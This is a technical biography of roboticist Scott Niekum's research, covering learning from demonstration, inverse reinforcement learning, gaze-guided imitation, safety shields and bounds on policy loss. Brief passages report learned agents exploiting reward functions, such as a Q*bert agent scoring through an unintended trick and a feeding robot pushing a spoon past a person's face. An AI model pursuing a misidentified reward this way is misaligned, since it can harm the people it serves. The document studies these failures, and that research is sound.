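# Scott Niekum's lab: from PeARL at UT Austin to SCALAR at UMass Amherst

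## Training under Andrew Barto and first robot work, 2009–2015

Scott Niekum is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies how robots and other AI systems can learn what people want. He directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR), whose work ranges from robots to large language models. According to his UMass Amherst page, the aim is to create AI systems that share human objectives and are safe to deploy. From 2015 to 2022 he ran the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL) at the University of Texas at Austin.

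In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot learning to clear a dinner table tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to a high total. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. It might add one point for every plate that reaches the dishwasher and subtract fifty for every plate that breaks. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given where the plates, its arms and the people are. In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person shows the robot how to clear the table, and the robot derives a policy from the recording. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a special case in which the robot infers from the recording what reward function the person seems to be pursuing, then uses it to work out its own policy. If someone later lays the table differently, a robot that copies the recorded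 movement may miss the plates, while one that has inferred where the plates should end up can find another way to get them there.

Niekum came to these problems through robotics. His CV lists a 2005 bachelor's degree from Carnegie Mellon University, with an additional major in cognitive science and a senior thesis on recognising rocks for robots that do science on their own. In September 2009 he began a PhD at UMass Amherst in the Autonomous Learning Laboratory of Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for laying the foundations of RL (ACM, 2025). In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Semantically Grounded Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations*, Niekum (2013) writes that Barto guided him closely in the early years on developing and presenting ideas, then gave him the freedom to follow the research even outside Barto's usual interests.

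Several of Niekum's labmates became long-term collaborators. George Konidaris, a senior member of the lab when Niekum arrived, steered him away from research dead ends and later co-authored papers with him. Two other labmates, Philip Thomas and Bruno Castro da Silva, wrote with Niekum a decade later on guarantees for learned systems. Niekum did much of his dissertation work during a six-month internship at Willow Garage, the company behind the two-armed PR2 robot. After his defence in August 2013, he spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow with Christopher Atkeson at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute.

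### Searching for reward functions

Niekum's first publications as a doctoral student concerned the reward function, which RL researchers usually treat as a given part of the problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had questioned that practice in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They searched a small set of candidate rewards by brute force and found that an agent can do better on its designer's measure of performance when it learns from a different reward. Niekum, working with Barto and Lee Spector of Hampshire College, replaced the brute-force search with genetic programming, which repeatedly scores a set of small computer programs and varies the best ones to produce the next set.

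The test world was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Drinking removed its thirst for one time step, after which thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent's score was the number of time steps on which it was not hungry. A reward equal to that score did not reward drinking itself, although the agent had to drink in order to eat. A reward function that also depended on thirst could reward drinking directly.

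In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Niekum reported that the evolved reward functions led to higher scores than the best one from the brute-force search. Adding two or four irrelevant variables, filled with random integers, slowed the search only a little. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, remarks in his entry for the fuller paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), that the improvement was statistically significant but seems slight in a fixed world. It was larger when the world changed or when agents had short lives.

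This work distinguished the outcome a designer wants from the reward an agent trains on. In the grid world, the designer could define that outcome exactly, as a count of time steps. Few household tasks can be defined so simply, which is one reason to let people show a robot what to do.

In a simulated task with coloured beacons, Niekum had an RL agent discover reusable skills by clustering the situations in which it reached important intermediate goals. The clustering found the expected three skills in all ten runs, and agents with these skills solved new tasks faster. But the method needed far more experience than anyone could collect on a physical robot. This gave Niekum another reason to have robots learn from human demonstrations, which provide much more information per minute. The rest of his dissertation is about extracting that information.

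### Cutting demonstrations into skills

Most earlier systems learned a single policy from a demonstration of a simple task, or relied on a person to divide a complex task into parts. Niekum objected that a good division may require knowledge of the robot's mechanics and internal representations, which an ordinary user lacks. His system starts from undivided recordings. In the experiments on the real robot, a teacher moves the PR2's arms through the task by hand. Ten times a second, the system stores eight numbers for the moving arm: three for the hand's position, four for its orientation and one for the gripper's opening.

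A statistical model then cuts the recordings into skills. It belongs to the family of hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the output of a process that switches between hidden modes. Here each mode is a simple law of motion:

yₜ = Aₖ yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The vector yₜ holds the eight numbers at time t, the matrix Aₖ belongs to mode k, and eₜ is random noise whose spread also depends on the mode. Each unbroken stretch of the recording in one mode counts as one instance of a skill.

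Niekum used the beta process autoregressive hidden Markov model, a version by Emily Fox and colleagues that infers the number of modes, and therefore of skills, from the data. An ordinary hidden Markov model needs that number in advance. The model's prior distribution allows an unlimited number of modes and makes different demonstrations likely to share them, while each demonstration can use its own subset in its own order. The program ran a random sampling procedure ten times, with 1,000 iterations each, and kept the most probable result.

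The equation describes how the hand moves from one moment to the next, regardless of its target. Two reaches for different objects can therefore count as the same skill, and the robot still has to work out which object each one is aimed at. The system plots the end point of every segment relative to each known object and to the robot's own torso. If the end points of several segments cluster when measured from the marker box, for example, those movements were probably aimed at the marker box. If a segment falls into clusters for more than one object, the system chooses the largest cluster.

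To repeat a movement in a new layout, the robot uses a controller known as a dynamic movement primitive:

τ · dv/dt = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + K f(s)

The term K(g − x) works like a spring that pulls the hand from its position x to the goal g, and Dv damps its velocity v. The system fits the function f to the demonstration by linear regression, and f bends the path into the shape the teacher showed. The variable s falls from 1 towards 0 during the movement, so the last two terms fade and the hand settles at the goal. The starting position is x₀, and τ sets the speed. If the relevant object has moved ten centimetres to the left since the demonstration, the system moves g by the same amount.

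*Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations* (Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, 2012) presented this method. In one task, a real PR2 had to pick up a marker and draw an X in the "robot" box on a whiteboard survey, ignoring the "male" and "female" boxes. It learned to do this in three new layouts from seven demonstrations, one of which ended in a different action. The model classed reaching for the marker and drawing the X as the same skill, and only the search for the relevant object distinguished them. In a simulated block-stacking task, the robot placed the block in all five new layouts, though in one the block then fell off because the camera had captured only part of the block beneath it.

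### Linking skills into a plan

At this stage the robot picked the demonstration whose starting layout was most similar to the current one and ran the skills from that demonstration in order. If it missed a grasp, it carried on with an empty hand. Other systems made every skill available at every moment. Niekum, Chitta and colleagues argued in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration* for a middle course, letting the robot choose at each step from only a few sensible options.

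The result is a finite-state automaton, which is similar to a flow chart. Each node is a skill, and an arrow leads from one skill to another if the second followed the first in at least one demonstration. When a node has several outgoing arrows, the robot compares the current positions of its arms and the objects with those in its recordings and chooses the skill that followed the closest match.

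Such a chart can wrongly put similar movements with different purposes in the same node. For example, a small twist of the wrist during a grasp can follow almost the same law of motion as the long twist that drives in a screw. Niekum's program separates such movements using what he called semantic splitting. For every node with more than one predecessor, it groups the recorded examples by what came before them. It splits the node if the groups relate to entirely different objects, lead to entirely different next skills, or differ significantly in duration.

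Users can then fill gaps in the demonstrations. When the robot makes a mistake, the user presses a joystick button, takes hold of the robot's arms and demonstrates the rest of the task. The system adds the correction to its recordings, divides all of them into skills from scratch and rebuilds the chart, which may now have a new branch for the situation that caused the mistake.

### The table-assembly experiment

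Niekum tested the full system on a small IKEA table. The PR2 had to pick up one leg, insert its screw end into a hole in the tabletop, switch arms, hold the tabletop and screw the leg in. He gave eight demonstrations and later two corrections. One correction showed the robot how to grasp again after a miss, and the other showed it how to pull a distant leg closer before grasping it properly.

He then compared four ways of choosing the next skill, with ten trials for each. One, following the approach of Pastor and colleagues, chose freely among all skills. The other three used the flow chart, one without splitting, one with splitting, and one with both splitting and the two corrections. A trial succeeded if the leg stood by itself when the robot let go. The operator could help by moving an object or the robot's hand by up to five centimetres, and counted each assist.

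| Position of the leg | Free choice | Chart without splitting | Chart with splitting | Chart with splitting and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and near (4 trials) | 4 failures | 4 failures | Assists: 1, 1, 2, 1 | Assists: 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| Too far away (3 trials) | 3 failures | 3 failures | 3 failures | Assists: 1, 1; 1 failure |
| Difficult angle (3 trials) | 3 failures | 3 failures | Assists: 2, 3, 3 | Assists: 1, 1, 2 |
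| Successes in 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Average assists per success | – | – | 1.86 | 1.33 |

When the robot could choose any skill, it mostly picked unsuitable ones or repeated one endlessly. The chart without splitting prevented the endless repetition but still mixed up movements with different purposes. Splitting reduced that confusion enough for the robot to succeed seven times. The three failures with splitting all involved the distant leg, where the arm stretched out fully and stopped far short of the grasp.

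Ten trials are enough to show that splitting mattered on this task. If it had made no difference, all seven successes would have fallen on one side of the comparison by chance only about once in 320 times. The increase from seven successes to nine could easily be due to chance. The two methods failed four times between them, and those failures would split by chance at least as unevenly as three to one more than half the time.

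The reduction in assists is also smaller than the 25-plus per cent Niekum reports, because his two averages cover different sets of trials. On the seven trials that both methods completed, assists fell from thirteen to ten. All of that gain came from the difficult angles. With the leg straight and near, the corrected chart needed six assists and the other method needed five. Only one of the forty runs succeeded without help.

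Nine successes in ten trials give only a rough idea of how reliable such a robot would be in a home. They fit a true success rate anywhere between about 55 and 99 per cent, and even that range assumes a fair sample of situations. Niekum had designed the distant and angled positions to resemble those in which he had given the corrections. The trials therefore show that the robot could reuse a correction in a similar case, which was the point of the experiment, but not how it would cope with other kinds of mishap. The equations guarantee that each movement controller converges on its goal, but no comparable guarantee covered the task as a whole.

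Further corrections did not eliminate the remaining assists. Most were due to small perception errors while the robot inserted the screw, and these had no observable pattern that the robot could learn to correct for. A separate experiment revealed a more basic limitation. Niekum showed the robot how to put a peg into a hole eleven times, and eight of the demonstrations included several failed attempts before the successful one. He hoped that the chart would come to include a loop for retrying. Instead, the model merged all the attempts into one long segment, because the type of motion stayed the same and the model could not represent a failed attempt. Niekum suggested that the method might have failed because it looked for statistical patterns of motion instead of the subgoals behind them.

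Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a demonstrator's goals. In *Learning Grounded Finite-State Representations from Unstructured Demonstrations*, the 2015 journal version of this work, Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues call IRL a notable exception to treating demonstrations as paths to mimic. Niekum had already proposed IRL as future work in his dissertation, so that a robot could infer a reward function for each skill and then improve the skill through practice.

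### Doors, drawers and staplers

During his postdoc, Niekum also studied how robots can learn from a demonstration how objects move. A drawer slides and a door rotates, but a door can also lock, and existing methods assumed that the connection between two parts never changes. In *Online Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Articulated Motion Models* (2015), Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues presented CHAMP, an algorithm that detects when this connection changes. It fits rigid, sliding and rotating joint models to successive stretches of a recording and looks for the most probable sequence of joints and switching times, penalizing models with more parameters. From a single demonstration with a stapler, it correctly found a rotating joint that then locked rigid. Because CHAMP relies only on observed motion, it can easily infer the wrong joint. If two unconnected objects happen to move in a straight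 line relative to each other, for example, it infers a sliding joint between them. Niekum and colleagues proposed that the robot move the objects itself to check.

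## The Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab at UT Austin, 2015–2022

Niekum became an assistant professor at UT Austin in August 2015 and directed the new lab, PeARL. Staci Norman, who announced the department's new faculty that September, described his goal as bringing personal robots into homes and workplaces with minimal help from robotics experts. Niekum told Julianne Hodges for *Professor Scott Niekum Teaches Robots to Help Humans with Dreaded Tasks* (Hodges, 2018) that an expert typically spent weeks or months programming a robot for one task in one environment. That could never work for large numbers of homes, so users would have to teach the robots themselves.

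In *New Faculty Profile* (Hodges, 2017), Niekum said he would like to see a pilot programme in Austin within five years, with home robots that people could reliably teach by demonstration. The robots would call an expert when they ran into a hard problem. He thought it would take 30 years to develop software that never needed help.

The Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab listed three research questions on its website. One was how human demonstrations and interactions, including cues such as language, gestures and gaze, can give a robot a head start in learning. Another was how robots can improve their understanding of the world by acting in it. The third was how robots can learn from varied, noisy interactions "and still provide strong probabilistic guarantees of correctness and safety". For example, a robot might keep getting better at clearing a dinner table while keeping the probability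 of a collision or spill below a fixed limit.

The lab used IKEA furniture assembly as its test task, as Niekum had in his dissertation. According to Texas Scientist's *How to Train Your Robot*, the task combines navigation, dexterity, planning and spatial awareness, so teaching a robot to do it is good evidence that the method works. But when a robot fails, it can be hard to tell which ability it lacked. The lab's studies of gaze and safety used simpler tasks, which let researchers isolate one problem at a time.

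### Students and grants

Seven of Niekum's doctoral students graduated from UT Austin between 2020 and 2022. Yuchen Cui looked for ways to make teaching a robot less work. In one of Cui's methods, the robot proposes the path it expects to learn most from, a person marks the good and bad parts, and the robot updates its estimate of the reward function. Akanksha Saran, whom Andrea Thomaz co-advised, studied what robots can learn from a teacher's gaze and voice. Prasoon Goyal, whom Raymond Mooney co-advised, used natural language to specify tasks, for example by turning instructions into rewards.

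Two students, Ajinkya Jain and Mincheol Kim, came from mechanical engineering. Jain extended Niekum's earlier work on doors and drawers to planning under uncertainty, and Kim, co-advised by Ashish Deshpande, worked on dexterous manipulation. Daniel Brown and Wonjoon Goo worked on learning from imperfect demonstrations. Brown's 2020 dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also develops bounds on how badly a learned policy could perform.

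Niekum's CV lists these larger grants from the Austin years. He was a co-investigator on the Navy grant and the 2019 National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, and the principal investigator on the others.

| Dates | Funder | Subject | Amount | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 – July 2019 | NSF | "High Confidence" learning under rich task specifications | $470,000 | Safety |
| Sept 2016 – Aug 2019 | NSF | Robots that get help from remote operators | $486,276 | Robotics |
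| May 2017 – Apr 2021 | Office of Naval Research | Evaluating policies using data from other policies | $900,000 | Evaluation |
| June 2017 – May 2021 | NSF | Long-term deployment of robot teams among people | $1,378,736 | Robotics |
| June 2018 – May 2023 | NSF CAREER award | Safe and efficient learning from demonstration | $524,605 | Robotics and safety |
| June 2019 – May 2020 | UT Austin Good Systems | Probabilistically safe imitation learning | $100,000 | Safety |
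| Sept 2019 – Aug 2022 | Army Futures Command | Human-AI collaborative search | $1,594,000 | Robotics |
| Sept 2019 – Aug 2022 | NSF | Natural language in robot learning | $749,411 | Robotics |
| Jan 2020 – Dec 2022 | Air Force Young Investigator Award | Learning from demonstration with contextual data | $450,000 | Robotics |
| Jan 2021 – Dec 2023 | Army Research Office | Learning to make long sequences of decisions | $864,415 | Decision-making |

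The three grants with an explicit safety aim add up to about $1.1 million, or a seventh of the total. Most of the money was for making robots more capable and easier to teach, but safety was part of the programme from early on. In the abstract of the "High Confidence" grant, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, the researchers proposed algorithms with guarantees on both a policy's expected reward and its compliance with a formal description of the task. They planned to test the algorithms on manufacturing robots, using small to medium amounts of data. Hodges reported in 2018 that Niekum compared such guarantees to the methods engineers use to make sure bridges and buildings are safe.

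The other 2016 grant funded work on robots that ask for help when things go wrong. In their slides for *Scalable Robot Autonomy through Remote Operator Assistance and Lifelong Learning*, Niekum, Thomaz and colleagues imagine a hotel robot that sets up and clears a catered breakfast. The robot checks its work for problems, such as a pancake that is burnt or stuck to the pan, and makes a new plan if necessary. If that fails, it contacts a call centre, where an operator sees what went wrong and corrects it.

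### Learning from a teacher's gaze

Suppose someone teaches a robot where to put down a ladle by placing it between a bowl and a plate. The person could mean "to the right of the bowl" or "to the left of the plate". Both produce the same movement, but if the bowl and plate are later farther apart, the robot needs to know which was meant.

Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, tested whether the answer could be found in a teacher's gaze. They recruited ten people who had worked with a robot arm and ten who had not. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded the scene and the point of gaze 50 times a second. They demonstrated the ladle task and poured pasta from cups into bowls. In some demonstrations they moved the robot's arm by hand, and in others they did the task themselves in front of its camera. Because of tracking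 problems, only 16 people's data were usable for each task.

Participants mostly looked at objects that mattered for the task. When they placed the ladle in the ambiguous spot, they looked longer on average at the object named in their instruction. The difference was statistically significant in the video demonstrations and when novices guided the arm, but the researchers do not report a significant difference when experts guided it. Gaze was harder to interpret in hand-guided demonstrations because people kept glancing at the robot's gripper.

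Saran and colleagues then added gaze to a Bayesian version of IRL, which estimates how probable each possible reward function is:

P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R | G)

R is a reward function, D the demonstrations and G the gaze data. P(D | R) is high when the demonstrated actions would earn a high reward under R. For the ladle, "right of the bowl" and "left of the plate" explain the movement equally well, so this term cannot distinguish between them. The gaze term, P(R | G), favours reward functions that give more weight to positions around the objects the teacher looked at longer. If a teacher looks at the bowl for four seconds and the plate for one, a reward function that gives the plate more weight gets a penalty of 4/1 = 4. The published formula for this term gives a penalty score that is never positive, so it is not strictly a probability.

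The researchers tested the inferred rewards in 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. They measured policy loss, the difference in true reward between the best placement and the robot's choice. With five video demonstrations, gaze reduced the loss from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl instruction and from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate instruction. These reductions averaged 67.4 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent for hand-guided demonstrations. Without gaze, the robot did well on the plate instruction and badly on the bowl instruction, as one would expect if it had guessed that the plate mattered.

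This is good evidence that gaze can resolve a particular kind of ambiguity, but the task was simple and the final test was in simulation. In a separate test, the researchers trained neural networks to recognise the steps of the pouring task. Gaze data raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in one of four comparisons and by only about one point in the others. The glasses are an obstacle to home use. Saran had already worked on using a robot's camera to estimate what a person is looking at, but Niekum told Hodges in 2018 that gaze was difficult to track accurately from video alone.

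Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, working with Ruohan Zhang and Niekum, next tried gaze on 20 Atari games. They used an existing set of recordings of human players and their eye movements. A neural network trained on the real gaze data produced a map of where a person would look in each image. The researchers used these maps while training the game-playing agents, which did not need any gaze data afterwards. The training objective was:

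total loss = (1 − α) · imitation loss + α · Σ g log(g/f)

For each patch of the image, g is the share of human gaze that falls there, and f is the share of the network's activity. The gaze loss is large when people look at a patch where the network has little activity, such as the one containing the ball in Breakout. The number α sets how much gaze counts. Saran and Short wanted to leave the network free to use other parts of the image. But the network's shares add up to one, so more activity elsewhere leaves less for the places people look at.

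They added this loss to three imitation methods: behavioural cloning, which copies the player's actions; a variant of it that infers those actions from the images alone; and T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations.

| Method | Demonstration data | Average improvement in score | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 15 minutes | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| Behavioural cloning from images alone | 300 minutes | 344% | 12 of 20 |
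| T-REX | 30 minutes | 390% | 15 of 20 |

The result for behavioural cloning is the most convincing, because almost every game improved. The larger averages depend heavily on a few games. Centipede contributed much of the 344 per cent, and the standard error of the T-REX average was more than 200 percentage points. The averages also underestimate the benefit, because they leave out games in which the original method scored zero and the new one did not.

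Training with gaze may improve performance partly by keeping agents from learning misleading shortcuts. When the researchers printed the player's previous action on the screen, ordinary behavioural cloning lost 48 per cent of its score on average, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained with gaze. The method did not always direct attention correctly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gaze map showed people looking at two places at once, and the T-REX network failed to attend to both. The method also required extensive tuning of α. Researchers are still pursuing the idea for physical robots. *GazeAct* (2026), a dataset of robot manipulation with human gaze annotations, cites the Atari paper.

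### Shielding a learning agent

A robot learning by trial and error can cause damage even when it has better information about a person's goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem, Niekum, his UT Austin colleague Ufuk Topcu and others, addresses this problem with a separate program that checks the agent's actions. The "High Confidence" grant supported Niekum and Topcu's part in the work, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018.

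The program, or shield, enforces a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn how to use as little energy as possible. Part of the rule is:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G means "always" and ∧ means "and". To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. When the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in every second. Between zero and one litre flows out.

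The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the agent opened it at 94 litres, six more could enter before it could close the valve again, bringing the level to the forbidden 100. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres, since up to three could drain out after the valve closes.

The researchers compute the shield automatically by treating the problem as a game against the environment. At each turn, the environment can do anything that the model of the tank allows, and the agent then chooses an action. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can keep from ever breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. The researchers also proved that the shield never blocks more than it must, given the model of the environment.

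A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The agent may receive a penalty for an unsafe choice or the reward earned by the replacement. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training because the agent may still choose unsafe actions.

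Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or, in one version, a moving opponent. In the other version, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. Only unshielded agents received negative total rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- **A simulated car.** The car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
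- **The Atari game Seaquest.** A submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not while it had plenty of oxygen and had not yet picked up any divers. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance.
- **The water tank.** Shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The shields for the grid worlds, car and tank each took no more than about two seconds to compute. Shielding can speed up learning partly because the agent can learn about several actions at once, including unsafe ones that it never carries out. In the grid world with the opponent, however, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe choices found the best route.

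All these tests were in simulation, and in Seaquest the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's internal state. A household robot would have to estimate such facts from cameras and other sensors, and its estimates could be wrong.

The main limitation is that someone must supply the rule and an approximate model of the environment in advance. The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the environment can do. If three litres a second could flow into the tank, for example, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some such model is unavoidable, because the shield cannot identify dangerous actions without one. But the model can be much simpler than the real environment, and the learning agent does not need access to it.

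Later researchers have tried to relax these requirements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the paper alongside work on shields for environments whose dynamics are unknown. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers guarantees that hold with a given probability, which are closer to what PeARL's third research question required. Even a perfect shield enforces only the rule it receives, so a robot that it keeps from breaking plates may still misunderstand where its owner wants them.

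## Learning rewards with safety guarantees at Austin, 2017–2021

Daniel Brown used IRL to infer goals that nobody had written down as rules. Between 2017 and 2021, he led four papers that brought the lab into value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match those of the people it serves.

### Bounding how much a policy could lose

Suppose a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know its policy loss, or how far it might fall short of the best possible policy. For a policy π and a reward function R:

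loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R, with later rewards counting for less, and V*(R) is the highest such total that any policy can achieve. But the robot is not given R, and infinitely many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations.

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (presented at AAAI 2018), Brown and Niekum (2017) used Bayesian IRL to sample many reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as types of terrain, and the absolute values of the weights must add up to one. Otherwise, multiplying every reward by ten would make the loss ten times larger without changing which policy is best.

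The method judges how well a reward function fits by assuming that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the highest total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking that action and c is the demonstrator's reliability. At c = 0 the actions are random, and at very high values of c they are almost always the best ones.

Suppose the program samples 100 reward functions, calculates the policy's loss under each and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The 95th loss is a reasonable estimate of the 95th percentile, but it could be too low by chance. The method therefore moves further up the list, to position k:

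k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With N = 100 samples, α = 0.95 for the 95th percentile and z = 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, k is 99, so the bound is the second-largest loss. If that loss is 0.3, one can be 95 per cent confident that the policy loses no more than 0.3 under at least 95 per cent of the reward functions, weighted by their probability given the demonstrations. The formula treats the samples as independent, but successive samples resemble each other, so Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th one in their grid-world experiments.

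They compared the method with a 2008 bound by Syed and Schapire in 200 random grid worlds, each with eight types of terrain.

| Demonstrations | New bound on the loss (95th percentile) | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

With the scaling used here, no policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, so the older bound ruled out no possible loss. Bringing it below 10 would take just over 200 demonstrations, and matching what the new method achieved with one would take 23,146. The new bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98 per cent of cases. But its guarantee is weaker than that of Syed and Schapire's bound, which covers every reward function that the features can express, however implausible, and does not require a model of how people choose actions.

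In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. They compared their method with a simpler bound based on how often features such as being in a particular lane occurred.

| Policy | Collisions | Simple bound on the loss | New bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
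| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The simple bound rated the safe driver worst because that driver kept to the right, while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random. The new method ranked all three drivers correctly because a driver who liked collisions would be unlikely to produce that demonstration.

These bounds hold only if the assumed features, prior and model of human behaviour are right. In the driving task, the reward could depend on the car's lane and on collisions but not on tailgating, so if the demonstrator cared about tailgating, no number of samples would reveal it. The prior treated all weightings of the features as equally likely. When Brown and Niekum gave a grid-world demonstrator a 20 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, the bounds were still accurate for values of c up to 10, but at c = 50 they were often too low because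 the method treated random actions as deliberate choices.

Brown and Niekum answer that their framework works with other priors and models of behaviour. They also suggest learning c from data, but someone still has to find out which assumptions are right.

Brown later used the same kind of bound to let a robot decide when it can stop asking for demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022), the bound fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations in a small grid world.

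### Learning from ranked demonstrations

IRL usually looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly perfect, so a robot taught by a clumsy demonstrator learns to be clumsy too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presented T-REX, which Saran and Short later combined with gaze. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that explains a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. An agent that pursues this reward may do better than even the best demonstration.

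T-REX relies on a preference model, a formula for how likely a person is to prefer one stretch of behaviour, B, to another, A:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards at every step. If R(B) is 3 and R(A) is 2, the probability that B is preferred is 20.1 / (7.4 + 20.1), or 73 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so 103 and 102 give the same result. A difference of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Niekum's group later proposed an alternative based on regret.

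In the Atari experiments, a neural network assigned a reward to what was on the screen, and training adjusted the network to make the known rankings as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano and colleagues had already used this model to train Atari agents in 2017, but their method needed thousands of human comparisons while the agent was learning. T-REX needed only 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs. For most games, the researchers cut the demonstrations into short clips and made 6,000 pairs from them. They hid the score and the number of lives so that the network could not use them.

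The researchers took demonstrations from partly trained RL agents and ranked each demonstration by its true score. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward alone.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

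T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. These figures somewhat overstate typical performance, since each is the average from the best of three training runs. A high score also does not prove that the network learned the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted the scores of better play. The agent still scored well because it learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

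The researchers also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They used eight sets of demonstrations of varying quality, and in seven the robot trained with T-REX travelled farther than the best demonstration. For example, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, covered 46.9 units of distance after demonstrations that reached 12.5 at most. In the eighth, a four-legged robot covered only 7.3 units, while the best demonstration reached 54.6.

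Rankings by people are less reliable than rankings by game score. Brown and colleagues had online workers compare videos of the Atari demonstrations and took the most common of six answers for each pair. Depending on the game, 59 to 88 per cent of the labels were correct. With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the labels were least accurate.

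In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum removed the need for human rankings. They trained an agent to copy the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of noise to its actions and assumed that noisier behaviour was worse.

Later work revealed a more serious weakness of learning rewards from preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He, Brown and colleagues used the same formula on three simulated robot tasks, training each reward function on more than 52,000 preferences generated from a known true reward.

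| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost all the training examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon ever farther in one direction, past the mouth and behind the head. It predicted preferences well on examples like those in training, but the robot moved into situations the examples did not cover as it pursued a high reward. Such failures are a reason to want a bound on the policy's performance as well as an accurate reward model.

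### Making the bounds fast enough for Atari

The 2017 method could not provide such a bound for Atari because it had to find the best policy for every reward function it considered, which would have taken more than ten hours of computing per sample. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which replaces the demonstrator model with T-REX's preference formula. The formula needs only the total reward of each demonstration, so Bayesian REX does not have to find any policies while sampling.

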